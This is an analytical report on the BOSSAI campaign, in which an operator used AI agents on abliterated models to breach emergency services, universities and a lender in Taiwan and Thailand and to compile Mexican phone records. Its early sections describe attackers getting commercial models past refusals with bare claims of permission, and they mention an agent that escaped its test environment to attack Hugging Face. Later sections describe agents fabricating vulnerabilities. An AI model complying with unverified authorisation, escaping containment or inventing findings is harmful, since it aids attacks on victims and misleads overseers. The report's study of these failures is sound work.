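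Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, found the same order of events in another case. The study used prompt logs (saved records of what people typed to AI models) that attackers had exposed by mistake. One attacker ran denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and a model objected only after the tools were finished. Users of a toolkit called Hephaestus met almost no objections. They had divided their campaigns among more than a dozen agents, each with a job too narrow to resemble an attack. BOSSAI had about as many agents, but its operator evidently made requests that the models recognised as attacks.

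It is harder to judge whether the models refused consistently, because that depends on how much the operator pushed them. Acronis remarked that nobody knows how the models would have reacted to a fake engagement letter from the operator. A model that receives such a letter in a conversation usually has no good way to check it, since it can't phone whoever supposedly signed it. The refusals in BOSSAI may therefore have depended as much on the operator not bothering to forge a document as on the models themselves.

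Biasini's study looked at other attackers, most of whom got models to do what they asked, usually just by saying they had permission. Some models asked for more. One responded to a request to test a company's systems by citing American computer crime law and asking for a written scope, a document that lists what the tester may touch. But responses to the same user could vary. In a set of 64 sessions with a Portuguese-speaking user, the model at one point required written authorisation before it would run an attack program against a live website. In other sessions it accepted a short claim to own the site and went on to help with attacks on passwords.

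Government testers had a similar experience. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, then gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that a first refusal doesn't reliably predict what a persistent user can get.

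Biasini's study may make refusals look weaker than they are. Its logs came from people using commercial tools such as Claude Code and Codex. An attacker who met a firm refusal and switched to a local model would have left a shorter record in those tools, so the logs probably overrepresent attackers for whom the tools worked. Biasini also gave no overall refusal rate and could not always tell an attacker from a legitimate tester, whom a model should help. Still, the evidence from BOSSAI supports only the limited premise that the models consistently resisted an operator who offered no proof.

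Acronis said the substitute models were worse than the commercial ones. It can't have compared them directly at attacking, because the commercial models did little or none of it. It may have been comparing their other work, such as coding. The claim is still plausible. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the International AI Safety Report, which put freely downloadable models less than a year behind the best private ones in capability. The security researchers WNYC consulted thought the gap might matter in hacking.

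A model can be less capable than the best ones and still be useful to attackers. Stokel-Walker reported that in tests by the AI company Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Biasini described a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly and was clearly the better tool for this attacker, however it would have scored on a general test. In at least one case, the attacker's agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

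The last premise is the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun the campaign with a stronger model. The confirmed breaches are evidence against it. As Reyes pointed out, the agents got in through default passwords, exposed systems and SQL injection, none of which is new. Weak models with standard tools could exploit these, so the refusals did not protect those organisations. A stronger model might have broken into some of the roughly 15 others that the agents attacked without a confirmed breach, but some of those may have had no weakness to find.

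The refusals probably made the campaign slower and less productive, although nobody can say by how much. The operator relayed findings between agents by hand, so every false finding took time away from real ones. A more reliable model would have let the operator follow up more real weaknesses in the same number of hours. However, the help with servers and code saved the operator time.

Driving an attacker to local models also has a drawback, because a company can't see what an abliterated model does on the attacker's hardware. When customers use a model on the company's own computers, the company can monitor what they do, and it can close an account or warn a victim. Acronis listed the harm that unmonitored abliterated models could do among its main concerns.

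## How much freedom the agents had and how often they erred

Acronis wrote that the operator gave BOSSAI's agents "excessive autonomy". Autonomy here means the number and kind of decisions an agent makes without asking. The kind matters at least as much as the number, because a single decision to copy a patient database could harm thousands of people, while choosing a scanning tool 200 times in a night has little consequence.

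### What the agents decided without asking

The operator told the agents not to ask questions, so during a job they had to settle any doubt themselves, such as whether a test had worked or whether a machine they came across belonged to the task. They had this freedom only within a job, because they depended on the operator to pass on their results.

It is less clear who chose the victims, which is probably the most important decision in a campaign like this. According to Lagonsin, the operator picked the Thai universities, whereas The Hacker News credited the agents with selecting the 489 potential targets there. Both accounts may be right if the operator asked an agent for a list and then picked from it. In that case, the agent would have had much less autonomy than if it had chosen a university and attacked it without approval.

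Agents in two other cases from 2026 seem to have had more freedom. *【Day 29】兩起自主 Agent 入侵案例* (vincentyc, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese forum for IT staff, summarises both. In one, an agent being tested on its hacking ability got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about four and a half days. Investigators reconstructed some 17,600 actions, or about 160 an hour, and no person directed the individual steps. In the other, which the research group Unit 42 investigated, an attacker's agent failed against its first targets, researched ten other families of software and chose new targets by itself.

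Acronis used the word "excessive" about two problems: agents that never asked questions passed over targets the operator might have wanted, and unmonitored models could harm other people. The remedies conflict, because if the operator had answered more questions, the agents would have had less autonomy but the victims might well have been worse off.

### Invented weaknesses and misread tests

A false positive is a reported weakness that does not exist. According to Lagonsin, BOSSAI's agents produced some by inventing weaknesses and others by mistaking failed tests for successes.

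Acronis linked invented results to weaker models, especially when they handle large quantities of data. Asking a model to find vulnerabilities may also lead it to invent them. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a personal blog post, describes AI models that assume unrealistic conditions so that they have something to report. The blogger saw this most often when somebody had asked a model to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious ones. As a hypothetical example, a model might warn that an intruder could delete a site's records if the intruder already has the administrator's password. BOSSAI's scanning agents had a similar task, and some of their hundreds of targets must have been reasonably secure.

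Misreading a test is a simpler mistake. Suppose an agent tries a password and the website returns its usual page with a small "wrong password" notice at the bottom. Because the page loaded without an error, a careless agent may conclude that it has logged in.

According to The Hacker News, a scanning tool wrongly reported that a server at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre had a critical flaw in Apache, a common program for running websites. The flaw would have let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

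A language model may not have caused this mistake. Ordinary scanners often infer a flaw from the version number a server reports, and they are wrong if the owner has fixed the flaw without changing the number. An agent would be partly at fault if it had repeated the scanner's result without testing it, but The Hacker News did not report what the agents did with it.

Reyes nevertheless cited this nonexistent flaw, along with the lack of confirmed access at most targets, as evidence that the agents were "noisy and error-prone". Acronis's account supports that description, but the lack of access is poor evidence for it, because an agent can make no mistakes and still fail against a well-protected system. For instance, the agents tried to guess logins for the national fire agency's portal with no confirmed success, but the passwords may have been strong.

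Anyone who uses such agents can catch many false positives by requiring proof, as Dolan-Gavitt explained in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. For example, an agent that reports SQL injection has to supply requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time. A separate program then sends the requests and times the replies. If the weakness is real, the reply times differ as expected. A strict check like this also rejects some real weaknesses that the agent can't prove in the required way, so its designer has to choose between more false positives and more misses.

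None of the reporting on BOSSAI mentions such a check. The operator may have had one for some tools, but it clearly did not work for all of them.

### What false findings cost the operator

Lagonsin reported that more than half of the high- and critical-severity findings from one of the operator's penetration-testing tools, which the article did not name, were false positives. Testers deal with the most severe weaknesses first, so errors in these grades waste the most time.

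Suppose such a tool reports 100 serious weaknesses, more than 50 of them false, and the operator needs ten minutes to check each one. The operator can't tell in advance which are false, so the operator has to check all 100, which takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. The table shows what the operator gets for those hours at different error rates.

| False findings out of 100 | Real weaknesses | Checking time per real weakness |
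|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 11 minutes |
| 51 | 49 | 20 minutes |
| 75 | 25 | 40 minutes |
| 90 | 10 | 100 minutes |

"More than half" fits every row except the top one, so the tool may have been anything from a nuisance to nearly useless. The statistic should not reassure defenders much, because even if 51 of 100 findings were false, the operator would still have had 49 serious weaknesses in other people's systems.

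Other AI agents have done better. Security Magazine describes a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study that compared AI agents with human testers. The agents found and exploited real weaknesses roughly 80% of the time, with some variation between set-ups. This rate isn't directly comparable with the figure for BOSSAI's tool, but it suggests that an attacker with better models and software could have wasted much less time.

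The same article argues that confident mistakes often don't matter to attackers, who can just try again, but can do real damage to defenders. This is partly right. A fire department that believed in a flaw that didn't exist might take its dispatch system offline to repair it, whereas an attacker who made the same mistake would lose some minutes. But each new attempt used time and computing power, and the BOSSAI operator was short of both. Attempts can also leave traces in the target's logs. 張 reported that Taoyuan's fire department said it would monitor its systems for abnormal logins and block malicious addresses, and an attacker who chases false findings gives the department more to notice.

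The volume of output made false findings harder to deal with. Acronis wrote that agents generate "troves of data", at times more than one operator can handle. Asking another agent to summarise the backlog is risky, because weaker models are prone to hallucinate when given large amounts of data. The summary may leave out a real weakness or report one that doesn't exist.

### The Honduran military host

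Lagonsin reported that during a search related to Mexico, an agent found a Honduran military host, a computer that appeared to belong to the country's armed forces. The agent judged the host outside the scope of its task and dropped it. Acronis's summary calls the target a military base, but "host" is more exact because an agent searching the internet finds computers.

In penetration testing, the scope is the set of systems the client has agreed to let the tester attack. BOSSAI had no client, so the scope can only have come from the operator's instructions, instructions built into one of the penetration-testing platforms, or the agent's interpretation of the task.

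Acronis treated the episode as a failure and an ironic result of too much autonomy. That is reasonable from the operator's point of view, since the operator apparently wanted to get into as many organisations as possible, and an agent that was allowed to ask could have checked with the operator in one line. The operator may have lost little, though. The agent dropped the host without attacking it, so the host may have had no weakness to exploit.

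There is little sign that the agent left a military computer alone because attacking it would be wrong or dangerous. The reported reason was that the computer was out of scope, and the attacker had no permission to attack anyone in Mexico either. The attacking agents also ran almost entirely on abliterated models. However, neither Acronis nor Lagonsin identified the model behind this decision, so it may have been a commercial one, and "out of scope" may have been a refusal.

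An agent working on a job about Mexico found a machine in Honduras and left it alone, most likely because it was following the wording of its instructions. The operator probably cared more about the job's purpose. If the instructions had told the agent to pursue anything valuable, dropping the machine would clearly have been an error. Acronis could probably settle this by publishing the instructions for that job.

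This obedience is not a safeguard, because an agent that is not allowed to ask questions must decide for itself, in every borderline case, whether to attack. This one left a military computer alone, but another agent with the same orders might attack a hospital that the operator never chose. Acronis also warned of scope drift, in which agents stray from their task.

### Why there is no overall error rate

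Acronis called the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported" and wrote that it had recorded many examples of failure. Those examples don't establish a rate, which would require counting all the agents' findings and determining which were wrong. The press coverage gives one such figure, "more than half", but only for the most serious findings of a single tool. Decisions such as dropping the Honduran host are harder to score, because people can disagree about whether they were errors.

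Attacks succeeded against about ten of the 25 or so organisations targeted, but this rate of about 40% does not measure the agents' skill alone. It also depends on the operator's preference for easy targets and the quality of each target's defences. Some of the successes consisted of collecting data that may already have been public.

Missed weaknesses are the hardest errors to count, because an agent that overlooks a flaw usually records nothing about it. Counting them would require testing the same systems again, more thoroughly and with their owners' permission. In a survey described in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026), more than three quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the survey to the company Cobalt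 and reports that the share of organisations relying on AI automation alone for testing fell by 20 percentage points. Cobalt sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The survey also doesn't show how often the tools miss flaws, since a respondent whose scanner missed one flaw in a year could give the same answer as one whose scanner missed dozens.

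In the Unit 42 case, according to vincentyc, the attacker tried more than 460 targets, and every break-in that the agent attempted by itself failed. The attacker carried out the successful attacks manually, including one that led to a data leak. Unit 42 found that the agent failed only narrowly, because its targets happened to have settings that blocked the attack. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for BOSSAI. The Hacker News and Lagonsin mostly credited the agents with the break-ins, but neither reported how often the operator took over.

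## What was targeted, exposed, accessed and stolen

The ten or so organisations that BOSSAI's agents reached did not all suffer the same harm. Agents copied records of emergency calls out of one system and found another that had no login at all. In Mexico, they may only have gathered phone listings that anyone could look up. Six terms help to keep the cases apart:

- Selected: the operator or an agent put the organisation on a list of possible targets. Nobody need have contacted it.
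- Scanned: agents sent requests to its machines to learn what software they ran or whether they had weaknesses.
- Attacked: agents tried to get in, for example by guessing passwords.
- Exposed: outsiders could reach data that they had no right to see.
- Accessed: agents got into a system.
- Extracted: agents copied data out of it.

Data can be exposed without an attacker ever finding it, as when a hospital puts its records online without a password. The line between access and extraction is less clear, because an agent can only read a remote record by receiving a copy of it. Extraction normally means that an attacker took a table or a batch of records, not that an agent read a single one.

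### The totals

Acronis listed the targets as emergency services, banks and lenders, universities, military systems, phone directories, online shops and gambling sites. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes reported a break-in at a bank, military system, online shop or gambling site. Much of the list therefore describes what the operator was interested in.

The same caution applies to the 11 countries. They include Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, and at least eight others where, according to Reyes, the agents had only scanned or queued targets. If 11 is the full total, the 25 or so organisations that the agents attacked or got into were all in the first three. The Hacker News wrote "at least 11", so there may be a few more countries. Taiwan was by far the most heavily targeted.

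"Hundreds of organisations" is harder to check, because a target may be an organisation or one of its computers. The operator's list for Thailand had 489 potential targets at 45 institutions. *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026), from the Thai news outlet SpringNews, credits Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency and describes the 489 as connection points or subsystems within the universities. The Thai list alone would justify "hundreds" if Acronis counted systems, but if it counted organisations, Thailand contributed about 45 and the operator must have listed many more elsewhere.

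The press reports describe six organisations where agents clearly got into a system or took data from one: Taipei's dispatch service, a dispatch technology vendor, a lending firm and three universities. Including the patient platform in Taipei and a Mexican directory website would bring the total to eight. The rest of the "about 10" may be public bodies whose data went into the Mexican phone list, or victims that the press did not describe. The agents attacked about 15 more organisations without a confirmed break-in.

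| Target | Furthest confirmed point | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei's 119 dispatch system | Extracted | Agents copied case records from seven districts |
| Taiwanese lending firm | Extracted | Agents copied account data |
| Three Thai universities | Extracted | Agents copied data on administrators and students |
| Fire-dispatch technology vendor | Accessed | Agents reached at least 18 database tables |
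| Taipei patient platform | Exposed, extraction unclear | Medical data from 2018 was open without a login |
| Emergency management information system | Exposed | Agents could read an administrator's identity |
| Two more Thai universities | Attacked | Agents found a real weakness, but no theft is confirmed |
| Mobile payment service | Attacked | The service accepted cards with the wrong security code |
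| National fire agency's login portal | Attacked | Agents guessed at logins without confirmed success |
| National disaster-response centre | Scanned | A tool reported a flaw that did not exist |
| Fire departments in five cities | Scanned | Agents identified the software in use |
| The other 40 Thai institutions | Selected, perhaps scanned | No result reported |
| Mexican households | Outside the scale | The operator compiled phone records, perhaps from public sources |

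### Taipei's dispatch records

The Hacker News treated the theft of the dispatch records as part of the most serious confirmed harm in Taiwan. The agents took the records through the dispatch system's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. An API is useful to dispatch centres because crews' tablets and hospital screens need the same information as the call-taker.

None of the coverage states whether this API required a login. If it did, the agents must have bypassed it or used somebody's credentials. Otherwise, the system was open in much the same way as the patient platform, and the agents only had to find the right address and send a request. The two cases would need different repairs. The coverage also omits the number of records and the dates they cover, so the theft could amount to anything from one day's calls to years of them, across seven of Taipei's 12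 districts.

As far as is known, the records contain no names, but a neighbour or an employer could often work out whom the ambulance came for from the time and street. The type of response may also suggest roughly what was wrong.

The Hacker News distinguished case records from live tracking, but this means only that the agents could not follow vehicles on a map. The records could still have been current, because they include the status of each case, and a status field is mainly useful if it changes while a crew is out. A program that repeatedly queried such a system for new cases might therefore have learned of a death within minutes. Nobody has reported that BOSSAI's agents did this, but speed greatly affects the value of the data, because undertakers have little use for month-old records of cardiac arrests.

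報新聞 reported that Taiwanese police allege the suspects obtained real-time data on the time, place and type of each call. That data came from national and Taoyuan systems, so it can't show how recent the Taipei records were.

Before BOSSAI, a hacker sold undertakers a feed of emergency calls that gave more precise locations than the street-level ones BOSSAI's agents copied. According to Taipei Times (2025), funeral companies commissioned the hacker in 2021 to study the interior ministry's dispatch system, and the intrusions began the next year. The ministry and the fire department of Kaohsiung, a city in the south, responded by publishing less data and tightening their controls, but the leaks continued. Taiwanese fire services therefore knew well before BOSSAI that somebody wanted this data and would work to get it.

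### Other emergency services

The vendor of fire-dispatch technology is the least understood of the confirmed victims. The agents got into its database with the default password for the root account, which normally has full control. They could probably have changed or deleted data as well as read it, although nobody reported that they did. They then tried and failed to plant a program on the server that would have let them run commands there. As far as is known, they got no further than the database.

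The contents of the 18 or more tables are unknown. They might have held real emergency calls from the vendor's customers, or invented ones that its programmers used for testing. A supplier is an attractive target because it may hold data or passwords for several fire departments at once, so the contents could change the assessment of the whole campaign. For now the case counts as access, with no confirmed theft.

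The agents found an encryption key in the code that an emergency management information system's website sends to every visitor's browser. The key let them read session cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognise logged-in users. These included an administrator's identity, which could help an attacker guess a password or write a convincing fake email. The Hacker News listed no confirmed compromise, and the agents apparently could not use this information to break in.

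The national fire agency's portal uses single sign-on, so one login opens several systems. A correct guess there could have been more useful to the attackers than any other in the campaign. The agents made many guesses with no confirmed access, but 張 reported that Taiwanese investigators name the agency as a victim.

In five cities, the agents only scanned fire department systems to identify the software running on them. The scans did no direct harm, but an attacker who keeps the results knows which systems to target when someone discovers a flaw in one of the programs.

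### The lending firm and the payment service

The agents used SQL injection against the lending firm and confirmed 16 injection points, according to Lagonsin. An injection point is a place on a website, such as a search box, where the technique works. One point may be enough to read the whole database, so 16 points do not mean 16 thefts. Given how many there were, the firm's programmers seem to have made the same mistake throughout the site, so fixing one page would not have helped much.

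The agents took account information, which might mean borrowers' details or the usernames and passwords of the firm's staff. The difference matters a lot to borrowers, because a list of people in debt is valuable to anyone who sells fake loans.

A mobile payment service let customers link a bank card to its app even when they entered the wrong CVV, the short security code printed on the card. The code is meant to stop people who have a stolen card number but not the card. Lagonsin did not report any stolen data or money in this case. The agents must have tried at least one card to discover the flaw, and nobody has explained whose card it was.

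### The funnel in Thailand

The Thai universities are the clearest example of a long target list leading to few thefts. The 489 potential targets were spread across 45 institutions, or about 11 systems each, which is not many for a university, where each faculty may run its own website. Agents confirmed SQL injection at five of the institutions (11%) and extracted data from three (7%).

These percentages are a poor measure of how secure Thai universities are in general. The operator put the systems that looked weakest first, which would raise the success rate, and may never have reached the end of the list, which would lower it. It is also unclear how many institutions the agents tested. SpringNews reported that they scanned all 45, whereas The Hacker News wrote only that they selected targets there.

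At one university the agents copied a table of administrators with 2,563 rows. Few universities have that many system administrators, so the table may cover everyone with an account in some office system, including former staff. The number of rows is therefore a poor guide to the number of powerful accounts. At the other universities, the agents took information about students. SpringNews warned that criminals could use the data to impersonate people, run telephone scams or get into further systems. Access to further systems is a particular risk if the table included passwords that staff had reused elsewhere.

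Two more universities had the same weakness. Lagonsin wrote that there was no confirmed data theft at either, while SpringNews wrote that confirmation was still under way. SpringNews's wording suggests that somebody was still investigating, perhaps the Thai agency or the universities. If they find evidence of theft at both, the number of Thai victims will rise from three to five. If the logs no longer exist, they may be unable to tell whether data was stolen.

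ThaiCERT, Thailand's centre for coordinating responses to computer attacks, advised organisations to check their websites and APIs for weaknesses, install updates promptly, require a second proof of identity at login, limit what each user can reach, watch their logs for scanning or unusual downloads, and rehearse their response to an attack. A second proof of identity would not have stopped the SQL injection, because the attacker gets data from the database without logging in, but it would make stolen administrator passwords much less useful. Limits on access can reduce the damage directly if they also apply to the website itself, since a page that looks up exam dates, for example, does not need to read the table of administrators.

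According to the Thai coverage, Thailand's cyber agency had commented publicly on BOSSAI by 12 November, eight days after Acronis published. That doesn't show that anyone had warned the universities before then.

### Whether the Mexican phone list was a breach

In Mexico the operator seems to have focused more on collecting personal records than on breaking into organisations. Lagonsin described a directory of homes in several cities and affluent neighbourhoods, with about 206,800 phone records that included names, addresses and postal codes. The operator also gathered roughly 124,000 records by scraping a directory website, or copying its pages with a program. The two sets total about 330,800 records, but this is not the number of people affected, because the sets may overlap and one household may appear several times.

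Security specialists don't consider compiling public information a breach, because nobody gets past any protection. Scraping is less clear-cut, since a website may forbid it in its terms or try to block it, but anyone can read the pages.

The main question is where the names came from. Among the sources Reyes listed for the larger set, the government statistics could show which neighbourhoods are rich and the postal code lists could put the addresses in order, but neither would normally link a named person to a phone number. The telecoms authority's data might have been a public list of the number ranges assigned to each area. In that case, the names probably came from somewhere else, such as an online directory, and Acronis listed phone directories among the targets. If the telecoms data was a list of subscribers, it was probably never public, and somebody must have leaked or stolen it.

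Some of the records may be made up. The agents invented weaknesses in websites, so they could also have filled gaps in a phone list with plausible names or numbers. None of the coverage mentions anyone checking the records against actual households.

On the evidence so far, the Mexican list is better described as a collection of personal data than as a breach. Acronis's summary places the confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, but this is weak support because the summary also leaves out the lending firm. A directory sorted by wealthy neighbourhood still makes telephone fraud easier, and it is more dangerous than the same entries scattered over thousands of web pages. Data protection laws often cover how people use personal data as well as how they obtain it, so the operator could have broken the law even if they did not break into any system.

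### Whether anyone copied the patient records

The patient platform had the most sensitive data and is the hardest case to classify, because Acronis's two accounts differ. It held patients' vital signs, heart traces and ambulance video. Acronis wrote in its summary that breaches at universities and emergency services "resulted in confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII" (exfiltration is copying data out, and PII is personally identifiable information). In its detailed account, Acronis describes the patient records only as exposed, as The Hacker News pointed out.

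Lagonsin's article counts emergency patient care records among the confirmed data theft, but later reports that the platform exposed medical data without credentials. The article relies on Acronis's findings, so it isn't independent evidence of a theft.

The two versions would agree if "medical data" in the summary meant the dispatch records, which reveal something about people's health and which the agents certainly copied. But Lagonsin listed patient care records and dispatch data separately, which suggests either that Acronis meant both or that Lagonsin filled in the details of a vague sentence.

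More likely, the agents opened some of the patient records and Acronis described this in two ways. Somebody had to look at the platform to learn that it contained heart traces and video. If an agent looked, it received at least part of the contents, which may have been saved in its log. One writer at Acronis could reasonably have called a few saved records exfiltration, while another, writing about the whole platform, called it exposure.

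Bulk theft seems less likely. A large collection of ambulance video would have taken up a lot of space on the operator's server and been the most alarming discovery in the investigation. Acronis counted the rows in a Thai university's table, so it would probably also have given a number if it had found thousands of stolen patient records. The summary may also be wrong, since people sometimes overstate claims when they condense a long technical analysis.

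The records are therefore best described as exposed. An agent probably viewed some of them, but nobody has shown a theft on a larger scale. Acronis could settle most of this by publishing the number and type of patient files it found on the server.

Even a firm answer about what BOSSAI did would not tell patients whether their records are safe. The coverage doesn't report how many people are affected or how long the platform had been open. The data dates from 2018, so it may have sat for years on an old, unmaintained system where anyone else could have found it. The fire department's access logs, if it kept them, are the best evidence of who did. Patients also have no remedy comparable to changing a password, which the Thai administrators can at least do.

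## Whether one person was behind BOSSAI

Acronis attributed BOSSAI to a lone operator, but Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three hackers. Acronis presents the case as a demonstration of what one person can do with AI agents, which would be less impressive if three people shared the work.

Acronis's attribution makes three claims: the server was the attacker's own, its files show one person at work, and that person was in Hualien City. The quality of the evidence differs for each claim. Readers may also take "lone operator" to mean that nobody sponsored the work, but Acronis did not claim that.

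### Who controlled the server

The server holding the hacking tools probably didn't belong to another victim, because it also held the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. Attackers often work from machines they have broken into, but they normally keep as little there as possible, since the owner might notice and wipe the machine. The BOSSAI operator ran the whole operation from what Acronis called "a single operational environment".

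"Own" is better read as "controlled", because Lagonsin described a fleet of rented servers, and a hosting company owns the hardware it rents out. The company may also have a false name on file for the customer. This casts little doubt on the claim that whoever ran BOSSAI controlled this server, which is the best-supported part of the attribution, but a second person could also have had the password.

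### How many people the files show

The Hacker News reported that the researchers were highly confident that the attacker was one person, but it did not explain how they reached that conclusion or give a probability. Security analysts normally use "high confidence" for a judgement that rests on good evidence but is not certain.

Several people can share an account, so its command history may not be the work of one person. To tell users apart, an analyst would look for simultaneous sessions from different places, notes addressed to a colleague, or a change in working hours. Writing style also helps, and Acronis had a large sample of it in the operator's orders to the agents, where a second author might have stood out.

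Still, people who work together can talk by phone or in person, leaving no record on the server. Someone who found customers, collected payments or rented the servers might never have logged in. The files can therefore support the claim that one person gave the agents their orders, but they are much weaker evidence that this person committed the crime alone.

In the earlier theft of emergency calls for funeral companies, an analyst who had only the hacker's computer might well have reported a lone operator. Taiwan News reported the arrest of one man, a 30-year-old from Kaohsiung. According to the Investigation Bureau's 2025 press release, a tip in August 2024 led investigators to him, and they searched his home in March 2025. They found his programs and equipment, and he confessed. When they widened the inquiry, they came to suspect people at several funeral businesses and two information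 engineers who worked with them.

### How Acronis could have known about Hualien

In its introduction, Acronis said the operator was in Taiwan but did not name a city. The Hacker News named one but gave no evidence for it.

The most likely evidence of the operator's location is an internet address. The graphics processors on the operator's premises had to exchange data with the rented servers, whose logs would normally record where the connection came from. Databases that match internet addresses to places often get the city wrong, and sometimes give only the provider's main hub, but such an error would more probably have pointed to Taipei than to a small city on the east coast. The operator could have used a service that disguises a user's location, though these services mostly run from data centres in larger cities. The operator may also have revealed the location by logging in to a personal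 account from the server or typing an address into a conversation with an agent.

The November searches are the best outside check on this claim. 張 reported that the Bureau searched the homes of the three suspected hackers and people connected with them in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The Bureau announced this on 16 November, a week after The Hacker News named Hualien City.

This could be a coincidence, but a fairly unlikely one. About one in 75 people in Taiwan live in Hualien County, which includes the city. If the three suspects had nothing to do with Acronis's operator and lived in random places, the chance that at least one of them lived in the county would be about 4%. The Bureau searched eight addresses, and if those were random, the chance that at least one was in the county would be about 10%. It seems unlikely that the Bureau went to Hualien because it had read Acronis's analysis,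 which came out eight days before the Bureau's first searches. The name of a city is little help in finding one person in it, and the investigators had been tracing connections since September.

### The motive and the question of a sponsor

Acronis wrote that it was "unclear" whether the attacker had any affiliation, or any goal beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, "presumably to monetize the activity". The high confidence that The Hacker News reported applies to the number of people involved and their location, not to the motive.

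Acronis also described the goal as "persistent espionage campaigns", and The Hacker News filed its article under cyber espionage. Espionage usually means collecting secrets for a government or a competitor, which fits poorly with a presumed financial motive. Acronis may have used the word loosely for any attack that copies data in secret.

Some of the targets, such as military systems and a national disaster-response centre, would interest a foreign state, and Taiwan was targeted far more than any other country. However, a state would have less use for gambling sites, online shops or a directory of well-off Mexican households. The operator was also short of computing power, which a government could easily have supplied. This doesn't rule out a state, since governments do hire cheap contractors who take other work on the side.

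The Taiwanese case gives some further evidence against a foreign sponsor. According to 報新聞, the suspected offences are breaches of the Telecommunications Act and the Personal Data Protection Act, and computer offences under the Criminal Code. The police did not mention Taiwan's separate national security laws, which cover people who work for a hostile government. Prosecutors can add charges later, but so far they seem to be treating the case as ordinary crime for profit.

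The Bureau's account is also more specific about money than Acronis's presumption. The Bureau alleges that the hackers sold undertakers records of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests, which most patients do not survive.

The income may have been modest. The Kaohsiung feed brought in at most ten funerals a month. If undertakers paid the BOSSAI suspects the usual rate from the New Taipei bribery case, those funerals would have earned them between NT$30,000 and NT$150,000 a month. One person could live on the upper figure in Taiwan, but split three ways it would be closer to a side income. That might explain why somebody was also collecting data on Thai students and Mexican homes. Nobody has reported what the suspects charged, or whether anyone bought the foreign data.

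### How the Taiwanese case developed

The hacking investigation started on 2 September, when police arrested the unlicensed undertaker for a drug offence. 詹 reported that officers called to a quarrel between the undertaker and a bereaved family searched him and found a vaping cartridge containing etomidate, an anaesthetic that Taiwan bans as a recreational drug. They arrested him on the spot.

Prosecutors in Taoyuan then set up a joint team of local police and Investigation Bureau staff, including the Bureau's cybersecurity unit. Unusual connections to the fire services' systems led the team to three men with technical backgrounds. The team also suspected the radio dealer of supplying the undertaker.

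The Control Yuan (監察院) had already described funeral businesses buying radios with police and fire channels programmed in. It also found that firefighters in New Taipei had leaked account names and passwords for the ambulance record system. An undertaker can therefore learn of a death through a radio, a corrupt employee or a hacker. Prosecutors may have to show which source this undertaker used for each death at which he appeared.

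詹 quoted a spokeswoman for the prosecutors as saying that the court had agreed to detain three people. 詹 identified them as the undertaker and two of the suspected hackers. 報新聞 gave the number as two because it counted only the people arrested in November. The court refused to detain the radio dealer, and the third suspected hacker was released on bail of NT$137,000. The detained suspects may not receive visitors, a restriction that courts use to stop suspects from agreeing on a story or having evidence destroyed.

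A Taiwanese court must find strong grounds for suspicion before it detains anyone, so the detention orders are some evidence against the suspects, though far weaker than a conviction. No report says whether the suspects admit the allegations, and the November reports don't mention an indictment. Taiwanese law allows two months of detention before indictment, with one extension of two months, so prosecutors have until about mid-March 2027 to charge the two suspected hackers or release them.

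It is unclear who sold the data to whom. In 張's report of the Bureau's account, the hackers sold it to undertakers. In 詹's, the arrested undertaker conspired with the hackers from April, and the information then went on sale to the funeral trade. The undertaker may have been a customer, a partner or a reseller. It is also unclear how many buyers there were, because the Chinese word used in the reports, 殯葬業者, can mean one undertaker or many.

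### What the fire authorities said

Taoyuan's fire department listed its new security measures, but in the statements that 張 and 詹 reported, it neither confirmed nor denied that hackers had taken its data. It also did not say how many calls were affected or promise to inform the families whose emergencies the undertakers allegedly heard about.

Neither outlet quoted the National Fire Agency, although investigators name it as a victim. The closest comment on the agency's systems came from Taoyuan's civil affairs department, which regulates funerals. The department left the break-in to the courts, but its deputy head said the city would penalise unlicensed undertakers. To help families spot illegal firms, the department said that a licensed undertaker will not ask them to book a funeral hall as if they were arranging the funeral themselves. That advice could protect families from some of the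 fraud, but it would not stop a stranger from learning of a death before they have told their relatives.

### Where the two accounts differ

Some of the differences come from where each side started, Acronis with a server and the Taiwanese team with an undertaker.

| Point | Acronis, with details from press reports | Taiwanese investigators |
|---|---|---|
| People | One operator | Three suspected hackers, an undertaker and a radio dealer |
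| Place | Hualien City | Homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan |
| Motive | Presumably money | Sale of cardiac-arrest data to undertakers |
| Dispatch data | Seven districts of Taipei | National and Taoyuan systems |
| National fire agency | Login guesses with no confirmed access | Break-in |
| Period | 12 days of observation | From April 2026 |
| Reach | 11 countries | Taiwan |

The case may focus on Taoyuan's fire department rather than Taipei's mainly because Taoyuan prosecutors are in charge of it. 張 also reported that the hackers attacked "central and local" fire agencies, which could include Taipei's. The five cities whose fire department systems BOSSAI's agents scanned may well include Taoyuan. Taiwan has six cities of the highest administrative rank, including Taipei and Taoyuan, so if the operator worked through that list, five would be left after Taipei. This is a guess, but Acronis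 could confirm or refute it.

The arrested undertaker worked in Taoyuan and needed to reach families within minutes, so he had little use for records of emergency calls in Taipei. If somebody took the Taipei records for the funeral trade, there was probably at least one other buyer. Alternatively, the operator may have taken them because the system was easy to get into, and planned to look for a buyer later.

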